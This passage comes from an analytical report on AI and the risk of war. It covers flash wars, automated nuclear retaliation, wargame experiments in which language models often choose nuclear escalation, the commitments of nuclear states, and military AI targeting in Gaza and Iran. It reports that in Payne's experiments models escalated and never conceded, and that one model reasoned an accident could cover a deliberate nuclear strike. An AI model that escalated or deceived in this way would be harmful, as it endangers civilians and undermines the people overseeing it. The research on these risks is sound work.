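War can also unfold more slowly than the flash crash, which makes it look safer. The worst phase of the crash lasted less than five minutes, while an intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and aircraft and ships take longer. The comparison therefore fits cyberattacks and short-range missile duels best and a nuclear exchange worst, unless states have decided to respond before the missiles land. However, a ballistic missile cannot be called back, so its flight time helps the side deciding whether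 to respond more than the side that fired by mistake.

### Earlier warnings and two sets of games

The idea of a flash war is older than the Overview. In 2017 Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argued in the journal Survival that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could interact in unforeseen ways and escalate a crisis at machine speed, comparing this to stock market crashes. Paul Scharre used the term "flash war" in his 2018 book *Army of None*. In 2020 James Johnson, then at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, studied what happens when leaders delegate the use of force to machines in advance. He argued that even AI that only supports decisions would be destabilising, because it would replace human empathy, intuition and critical thinking.

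Nobody has yet seen a flash war, so these are arguments rather than observations. The closest substitute for observing one is a wargame, in which people play the governments and commanders in an invented conflict. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one on AI and autonomous systems for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which dealt with conventional war. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

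The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve, a motive that the Overview leaves out. A government might hand over control to frighten the enemy, even when its officers would be fast enough. The threat works only if the enemy believes that nobody can easily take back control, so the government has a reason to make its own safeguards look weak. RAND's researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals that states send in a crisis, especially those meant to calm it.

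One game can show that something is possible, but not how likely it is. *Algorithmic Stability* describes a series of crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington ran as a randomised trial in early 2023. The researchers varied how much AI the rival power had and found no observable effect on the players' strategies. This result is compatible with RAND's because the two studies tested different things. The trial tested how people respond to a rival that may have more AI, and its players made their own decisions. In RAND's game, the trouble came from systems that acted faster than the players could. Together, the games suggest that AI may be fairly harmless to crisis decisions until people let it act on them.

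### The dead hand

The best-known example of automated retaliation is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the "dead hand". It was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Special missiles would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the silos, bypassing the usual chain of command.

A reserve command post could issue the order only if it had the leadership's preliminary command, confirmation of nuclear explosions, and evidence that both the leaders and the General Staff's main command post were gone. In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic version. They would have warned the other side and then switched it on during a dangerous period. Podvig found that the idea did not win enough support and that the system never operated this way. Someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation,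 although it is unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

Unlike the machines in the Overview's story, Perimeter could not have launched on a false radar signal, because it needed nuclear explosions. A system that waits for explosions lacks the speed that makes a flash war possible. Perimeter may even have made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who are sure that someone will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to fire in a hurry.

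In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American dead hand in the online magazine War on the Rocks. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and give the order, so the United States might need an AI system with responses its leaders had chosen beforehand. Such a system would be much closer to the Overview's machine, because it would be meant to respond before the attack had done its damage.

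Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, disagreed within weeks. He strongly favoured AI elsewhere in the military, but said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Engineers would also have to train and test the system on simulations, because no country has ever detected a large nuclear attack, and they would first discover many of its errors in use.

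### What a human check is worth

A simple calculation shows how much could depend on a human check. All of its inputs are invented, so only the comparisons between the results mean anything. It assumes that:

- each of two states has a false alarm serious enough to trigger retaliation once every 50 years on average;
- a human check stops 99 percent of these, while an automated system fires every time;
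- when one state fires by mistake, an automated rival always fires back, while a rival whose officers must approve does so half the time.

An accidental exchange means both states have fired. With human checks on both sides, each state fires by mistake 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 times a year, and its rival fires back half the time. Together, the two states' mistakes cause 0.0002 exchanges a year, or one every 5,000 years. If the first state removes its check, it fires by mistake 0.02 times a year, which leads to 0.01 exchanges a year. The second state's rare mistakes add another 0.0002, because the automated side always fires back.

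| Arrangement | Chance of an accidental exchange in a year | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Human checks on both sides | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| One side automated | 1.0% | 26% |
| Both sides automated | 3.9% | 70% |
| Both automated, with a second sensor that rules out 99% of false alarms | 0.04% | 1.2% |
| Human checks on both sides, but they stop only half of false alarms | 1.0% | 26% |

The danger grows about 50-fold when the first state removes its check, and about 4-fold again when the second does. The state that keeps its officers is exposed almost at once to the other's mistakes and can do little except restrain its own response. Automating as well would make its position worse, unless automation protected it in some other way.

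With these numbers, a good second sensor is nearly as effective a check as a human officer, provided the two sensors fail for different reasons. If the same unusual sunlight causes a false alarm in both, the second adds no protection. Similarly, an officer who approves retaliation for half of all false alarms because the computer is usually right leaves both countries about as exposed as if one of them had automated completely.

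More accurate AI could make up for removing people, but two automated states would need 200 times fewer false alarms to be as safe as two states with human checks. If false alarms were only ten times rarer, the yearly chance of an accidental exchange would still be 20 times as high as with human checks.

This calculation leaves out the possible benefit of automated retaliation, which might deter a deliberate attack because the enemy could not hope to win by striking first. In this example, a state that automates alone adds about one percentage point a year to the risk of an accidental exchange, so automation would have to reduce the yearly risk of deliberate war by more than that for the total risk to fall. This might be possible during a severe crisis, but it is very unlikely in ordinary peacetime. A government would also most want to remove the human check during a crisis, but officers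 are most likely to believe a false alarm then, so the check may already be at its weakest.

### How bad would it be?

A flash war between two fleets with conventional missiles could kill thousands of sailors in an afternoon, far fewer than the million deaths that Maas and colleagues require for a global catastrophe. It would also tend to stop once ships and batteries had fired the missiles they had loaded, because people would have to decide whether to resupply them. A conventional war could still kill millions over the following months, but by then governments would be choosing to continue it.

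Two states with automated nuclear retaliation, however, could pass the threshold within an hour. Few governments want such a system, so a more plausible route is a conventional flash war that destroys something a nuclear power depends on, such as its early-warning radars. Its leaders would then have only minutes to decide whether a nuclear strike was coming, and they might order a nuclear attack in a crisis that a machine had started.

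Extinction is much less likely. A 2025 RAND study of extinction risk from AI considered nuclear war and concluded that even the world's full stockpile would be unlikely to kill everyone, because people are so numerous and widely spread. A large exchange would still be among the worst events in history, and famine would follow. Survivors might never rebuild what they had lost, which would make the war existential in the Overview's sense. There is little reason to expect such an outcome from a flash war unless it involves the largest arsenals.

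The loss of control would also be more limited than the word "permanently" implies. People could not stop the machines during the exchange, but the survivors could switch them off afterwards, and probably would, since the machines in this scenario would not resist. Control might be harder to regain if the leaders had died and their forces still had orders to retaliate. Someone would then have to persuade the remaining commanders to stop, or reach the remaining machines, without the codes and communications that the war had destroyed.

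## Do AI models escalate when they are put in charge of a crisis?

None of the machines in the Overview's story of an accidental war assesses whether the war is worth fighting. A language model can read an account of a crisis and recommend a response, but the 2023 overviews had no data on what it would choose when its information was correct. Researchers have since run experiments in which the rate of nuclear use ranged from almost never to nearly every time. Most of this variation probably comes from how they set up the tests.

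### Two early experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one language model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations (no conflict, an invasion and a cyberattack).

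The researchers scored escalation with points. A peaceful action scored −2, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26 even when the game began without a conflict. No model de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, all of them built up their armed forces, and some scores jumped by more than half in a day for no obvious reason. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used nuclear weapons in roughly 0.2 percent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did.

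However, the score can mislead because it adds up points across all of a model's actions, so frequent posturing can score higher than an occasional nuclear strike. In the games that began without a conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 points without any violent acts, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 even though it sometimes launched nuclear strikes. GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Halfway through, they learned that an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each version of the instructions, and wrote out a discussion among imaginary advisers before choosing.

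GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but made GPT-4o more aggressive than they were. The models' choices did not differ significantly when the instructions described every adviser as a strict pacifist rather than an aggressive sociopath, so the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

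In another early game, an AI system was more cautious than people. George Mason University hosted the game, a simulated Taiwan crisis, in December 2023. A human team and the AI each acted as the US National Security Council against human players representing China. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the humans kept escalating, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. This was a single event, and all the models from this period are long obsolete.

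### Nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested much stronger models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They led two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, through 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, every model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

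In 95 percent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons against military targets. In 76 percent, at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack, the kind that would destroy cities. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight games with a deadline. Payne suspects that safety training made the model restrained until defeat looked certain. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

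The game's rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side took the more forceful action gained territory, and territory decided the winner. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. Using nuclear weapons was therefore often a sensible way to win this game, and making a concession meant losing territory.

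Still, the rules did not make nuclear war inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Playing with the same restraint against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game that had no deadline.

### The same model in different tests

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for single decisions instead of running whole games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which real country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that country's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They ran every version five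 times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements 69 percent of the time.

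The benchmark extends an earlier one on foreign policy decisions in general (Scale AI, *Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026). According to Jensen and colleagues, previous work on foreign policy advice found that models differ widely and that their advice changes with the country they are advising.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in scenarios where a nuclear launch was the winning move, with 30 runs for each combination of scenario and language. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country against one that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The model chose only the last of ten moves, after being told that the country's leaders expected it to win. Even when the country was already winning comfortably, four models, including GPT-5.2, launched in every English run. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but it did so in 90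 percent of runs when its side was losing.

Because GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these experiments, it gives an idea of how much the setting matters.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question with five possible answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns against another model | 17% of games |
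| Payne, with a deadline | At most 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent, already winning | One move, with no possible retaliation | 100% of runs in English |

Part of the difference arises because a low rate of nuclear use per answer can add up to a high rate per crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 48 percent of games would include it. But the number of decisions cannot explain Touchent's result, which involved a single move, or the effect of Payne's deadlines. Games without a deadline lasted about twice as long, which gave GPT-5.2 more opportunities to use nuclear weapons, yet it used them far less.

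### Why would a model escalate?

One explanation is the text that models learn from. Rivera and colleagues suggested that scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have made a similar argument about the large literature on deterrence and coercion.

Touchent's experiment gives this idea some support. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of English runs but only 17 percent of Japanese ones. The language of its reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. In a follow-up test with a country that was already winning, Sonnet launched 93 percent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The rest of the prompt was the same English text. In Japanese it often brought up moral costs and millions of lives, which the prompt never mentioned.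 Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, although he could not inspect the training data. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

Later training can also change what a model does with that text. Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4-Base, which lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, and about 7 percent of its actions were nuclear. The finished GPT-4 took no nuclear actions. But a model picking at random from 27 actions would choose each one 3.7 percent of the time, so the base model's rate may reflect confusion as much as aggression.

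The goals in the prompt seem at least as important. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. When the models set their own aims, they avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the other results. Payne's and Touchent's models faced strong pressure to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a recommendation and kept no score.

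Much smaller changes can matter too. With its side already winning, Sonnet launched in 40 percent of English runs. Touchent then added one sentence telling it to reason in English, which more than doubled the rate.

League and Dawson also let their models describe moves freely, whereas most experiments offer a fixed list. A list can leave out sensible steps, such as a private message to the enemy or a request for more information. Jensen and colleagues checked this by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, but most of the alternatives they proposed across all subjects resembled a listed option. A better list would probably change some answers but not remove the tendency to threaten.

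It is also unclear whether models treat the crisis as real. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. They may also respond to signs that nobody will die. Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike but cooperated when he presented it as a board game. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, yet the models still escalated. However, the countries were named after colours, which may have revealed that the crisis was fictional. This is hard to rule out in any experiment, because a convincing fake crisis would need far more detail than a few pages of text.

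### Whose country is it?

Naming real countries in a crisis scenario affects models' answers. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines. In a sample of answers for China, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

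Doctrine is a less convincing explanation for the results of an informal test by Fitoussi (2026), *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*. An enemy missile battery was about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the enemy side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the civilians on the enemy side were Chinese and in none when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, so one model's results are weak evidence about another's, even from the same company. A country that relied on such a system might get worse advice against some enemies than others, and tests with invented countries would not detect the difference.

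### Choosing war and making a mistake

A second sensor could catch a false alarm, but it would not stop a model that assesses a crisis correctly and chooses to attack.

Some of the escalation in Payne's tournament was deliberate and some was accidental. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule meant to imitate accidents sometimes replaced a model's move with a more extreme one. In one of those games, GPT-5.2 had chosen several tactical strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. Payne's totals for all-out war include these accidents, so his figure for tactical use may also include some strikes that no model chose.

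The accidents also test whether a machine that can reason might stop a flash war that a simpler one would continue. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, and it could have told its opponent. Models sometimes looked for an advantage in the accident instead. Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move, because the enemy would assume both were planned. A human government might be tempted to do the same, but these responses give little reason to expect a language model to de-escalate after a mistake.

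### From a game to a real command post

These experiments can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike, and under what conditions, but not how likely it would be to do so in a real crisis. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it might behave differently from the models they tested. Model versions also change faster than researchers can repeat the games.

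The evidence that models are more warlike than people is particularly thin. Payne's tournament had no human players, and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has no human answers for comparison. Payne writes that Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than experts, but their results were more mixed, and the George Mason game produced the opposite result. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that language models playing wargames provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis.

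In *Position*, Matlin (2026) says that such games are useful for stress-testing a model that might influence decisions, but that passing them does not make the model safe. He also warns about games in which a model decides both what the players attempt and what happens as a result. In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 wrote the consequences of every action, so some of the escalation may have come from how it described them.

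Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model is more likely to advise the people who make them, and it could still do harm in that role. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could make nuclear war more likely by amplifying leaders' blind spots, overwhelming them with information and speeding up escalation.

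When a model is used as an adviser, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model gave the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that another run might have given a different answer.

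## Have armed forces handed over more decisions since 2023?

Since 2023, armed forces have given AI much of the work that precedes a decision, such as sorting intelligence and proposing targets, while people have formally kept the decision. In the Overview's story, leaders who have insisted for years on a human in the loop gradually give up that requirement. No nuclear-armed state has announced such a change. In Gaza and Iran, though, the people who approved strikes sometimes seem to have had too little time, or too little information of their own, to notice when the software was wrong.

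The prediction is hard to test for conventional weapons because there was never much of a rule requiring human control. American policy did not require a human in the loop in 2023 and still does not. The important question is whether the person who approves a strike could realistically have refused it. Several governments have made explicit promises about human control of nuclear weapons.

### What nuclear-armed states have promised

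The Overview asked every nuclear state to make clear that a human will always decide whether to launch. On 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp (2026) had argued for this step, and in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* they called it a valuable first one but thought much work remained.

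France and Britain make a broader promise of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This would cover the analyst who interprets a radar signal and the crew who carry out the order. The US–Chinese wording covers only the decision itself, so a president could act on a report that no person had checked and still comply with it.

The defence act that the US Congress passed in December 2024 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. The statement carries no penalties. A stricter bill from April 2023, which would have barred federal money for nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, did not pass.

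The widest attempt at a common rule was a non-binding resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which the UN General Assembly passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The table combines the affirmations the Assembly noted with the votes and reasons Mennesson and Harjani (2026) collected in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

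| State | Affirmation the Assembly noted | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | With China, 2024 | Against | The text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command |
| China | With the United States, 2024 | Abstained | Similar to the American one |
| France and Britain | Long-standing policy | Against | The same as the American one |
| Russia | None | Against | Nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first |
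| Pakistan | None | Abstained | The text covered too few risks and ignored differences between nuclear states |
| India | None | Abstained | None reported |
| Israel and North Korea | None | Against | None reported |

The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic as the other three opponents.

A vote against this resolution is weak evidence that a government wants machines to launch its missiles. Three of the states that opposed it had already promised human control in some form, and the Assembly was asking for more than that, including oversight of whole command systems and published policies on a subject that nuclear states prefer to keep secret. But the votes do show the limits of those promises, because the governments were willing to reserve the launch decision for people but not to let other countries set terms for everything that feeds into it.

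None of the reported reasons refers to a rival, though the American explanation for a related vote comes closer to doing so. The United States supported a general resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in November 2025, objecting that it might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralized control of the technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, considered this consistent with President Trump's talk of a "race" for global dominance in AI. That is Klare's interpretation, but the technology does not easily explain why the American vote changed within a year.

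There has been little progress since. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says governments have found it relatively easy to disavow launching nuclear weapons by algorithm but have made no formal commitments to renounce it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In December 2026 the parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*), but the nuclear powers did not attend.

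Researchers at Perry World House are still fairly hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. They argue that armed forces absorb AI slowly enough for an agreement reached now to stay relevant for years, and that this matters more than the speed of AI research. Testing standards for commercial AI are also partly public, so governments could refer to them in a treaty without revealing secret programmes. These are good reasons to think an agreement could work, but neither gives Russia or the United States an incentive to sign one.

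### Where AI enters nuclear work

In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in his speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months after the remark, Scharre and Depp reported that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They named cybersecurity for nuclear command systems as one area where work continued.

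Both descriptions may be accurate. A headquarters can rely on AI to read its intelligence while the equipment that transmits launch orders stays much the same. Commanders also have a reason to emphasise AI when their department has told them to build an "AI-first" workforce.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, reports that AI is entering supporting tasks, including intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and advice to decision-makers, and that early warning may follow. American warning systems are already partly automated, but Agahi notes that human operators still interpret the incoming data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit plans software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

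Such software could shape a decision that a president still makes, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the daily chance of an attack were one in a million, as it might be in calm times, only about 0.1 percent of its alarms would be real. If a crisis raised that chance to one in a hundred, about 91 percent would be real.

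The sensor works equally well in both cases, but the judgement of how likely the enemy was to attack before the alarm is different. That judgement has to come from diplomats, spies and analysts. If they also rely on AI, a president could receive an alarm from one program and the reason for believing it from another, without anyone having examined either closely. Two programs that learned from the same intelligence might well make the same mistake.

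The Nuclear Threat Initiative considers a human in the loop important but insufficient, because it is unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI leaves so little time to decide that they need it to keep up. It recommends regular, independent "fail-safe reviews" of nuclear systems to find ways they could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. Such reviews have depended on the assumptions that systems mostly behave as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, and neither may hold for current AI. Kimball similarly worries that speed could weaken human oversight of launch decisions and of the war plans that officers write long before a crisis.

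A state could carry out such a review alone, but the other side would learn little from it unless the two governments agreed on what to disclose. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human authority into operational safeguards.

These are warnings about what could happen, and nobody has reported a nuclear alert caused by AI analysis. The Nuclear Threat Initiative supports its case by pointing to Ukraine and Iran, where armed forces already use many of the same tools with conventional weapons.

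### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives the clearest example of combat taking a decision away from a person. Pilots steer small attack drones by radio, and the enemy jams the signal. The usual solution is software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the last stretch by itself. The pilot still decides what to hit but cannot call off the attack once the link is lost. This is a fairly modest handover, since many older missiles work the same way.

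Arbel and Tokson say some drones in Ukraine already search an area and choose their own targets, which would be a much larger handover. According to activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones that can strike independently have been used in some conflict zones, but not widely. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, described growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. These accounts may differ only because they cover different machines. As in Libya, outsiders still cannot tell from the wreckage whether a person chose the target.

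The activists' estimate deserves some weight because they want a ban and have little reason to understate the problem. If they are right, people were still choosing the targets for most drones even after years of intense fighting between two industrial armies. The pressure to change that comes mostly from jamming rather than from the other side's AI.

### Approval without much checking in Gaza and Iran

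In Gaza the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas. The Israeli magazine *+972* reported that early in the war personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender's choices, although the system was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time (recounted in Keating, 2026, *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*). Some of the magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army disputed the account and described its software as a tool that helps analysts.

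If the sources are right, the army kept a human in the loop but lost most of the benefit of doing so. In twenty seconds, an officer could notice something absurd but could not find out whether a name belonged to a fighter or to someone with the same name. The officers had some real control because they could refuse, but they had little information on which to base a refusal.

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and software generated hundreds of the coordinates, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though each presumably got much more time than that, because many teams work at once and can prepare targets before a war. Reviewing each target carefully for an hour would still take a great many people.

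One of the strikes that day hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Agahi. Preliminary findings reported by CNN suggested that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a later Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures. Someone had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and the military's systems did not share information with one another.

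In the Minab strike, a machine therefore did not choose to attack a school, and the same error could have happened without AI. Armies bombed the wrong buildings because of old maps long before they had targeting software. But someone had apparently written down a relevant warning, and it never reached anyone who could act on it. A slower campaign would have given others more chances to find it.

Palantir, which makes the Pentagon's Maven targeting system, responded with upgrades that make the software recheck the intelligence behind a target before recommending it. This may well save lives, but it also gives the software more of the checking that a person might have done, and it will probably make officers more willing to trust its recommendations.

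Neither case fits the Overview's account of rivals forcing each other to speed up. Hamas had nothing comparable to Lavender, and nobody has suggested that the Americans hurried because of Iranian targeting software. The Israeli and American militaries both had a large advantage and used AI to strike more targets than their staff could otherwise have found. Rivalry may have had an indirect effect, since the United States developed much of its military AI with China in mind, and an army that has such tools will use them against weaker enemies too.

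### The Chinese ship

In the incident closest to the 2023 fears, the American military nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an AI chatbot misidentified its cargo, CNN reported on 18 September 2026. This happened in the Middle East earlier that year, during the war with Iran. According to the Straits Times' summary, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), forces prepared to intercept the ship because American intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. An analyst had used the chatbot to assess the intelligence on the cargo.

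According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation and called it off. Military aircraft were already in the air. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

The account depends on four anonymous sources. It leaves out how the officials found the mistake, what the analyst had asked the chatbot, and what the ship was really carrying. Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The claim about war is also one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding with a protest, a seizure of its own or a naval confrontation, and both governments would have had days to calm things down.

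Human checks in this incident failed at first, when an analyst accepted a false answer and superiors built an operation on it. They worked later because boarding a ship takes preparation, and somebody used that time to look again. If a system had been authorised to act on the report immediately, there would have been no second look. But only the analysis had been automated, and people gave all the orders, so a war that began this way would have been inadvertent rather than accidental, in the terms that Maas and colleagues borrowed.

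Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on.

### Automation bias

Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias. People trust automated systems too readily and overlook problems those systems don't flag. The analyst in the shipping case accepted a wrong answer. Officers who relied on a target list that omitted the school at Minab would have had no prompt to check for a school.

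Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran an early laboratory test, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which people performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even when it was contradicted by other instruments that they knew to be completely reliable.

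*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries performed an identification task in a military setting when they could take advice from a human or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

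If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them worse at catching errors, by teaching them enough to trust the system but not enough to recognise its failures. However, the participants were members of the public who weren't responsible for anyone's life. Officers have more training and more to lose, but also less time and superiors waiting for targets. It isn't obvious which of these differences matter more.

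More accurate software does not necessarily reduce the number of mistaken strikes, because an army may respond by attacking more targets. Suppose analysts working by hand propose 100 targets, of which 10 percent are wrong, and a careful review catches half the errors. Five mistaken strikes remain. If software proposes 1,000 targets and only 2 percent are wrong, but reviewers with less time catch a tenth of the errors, 18 mistaken strikes remain. These figures are invented, but they suggest that accuracy per target is a poor measure of safety when the number of targets can grow tenfold.

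With a nuclear launch, by contrast, a leader would face one decision rather than a thousand. The leader could consider it more carefully, but might have only a few minutes to do so. Leaders also get almost no practice with real alarms, so they have few chances to learn when the system is wrong.

### Was rivalry the stated reason?

Three disputes and decisions in 2026 were about how much freedom armed forces should have to automate. Competition between states, the main cause in the 2023 argument, was seldom the official reason given.

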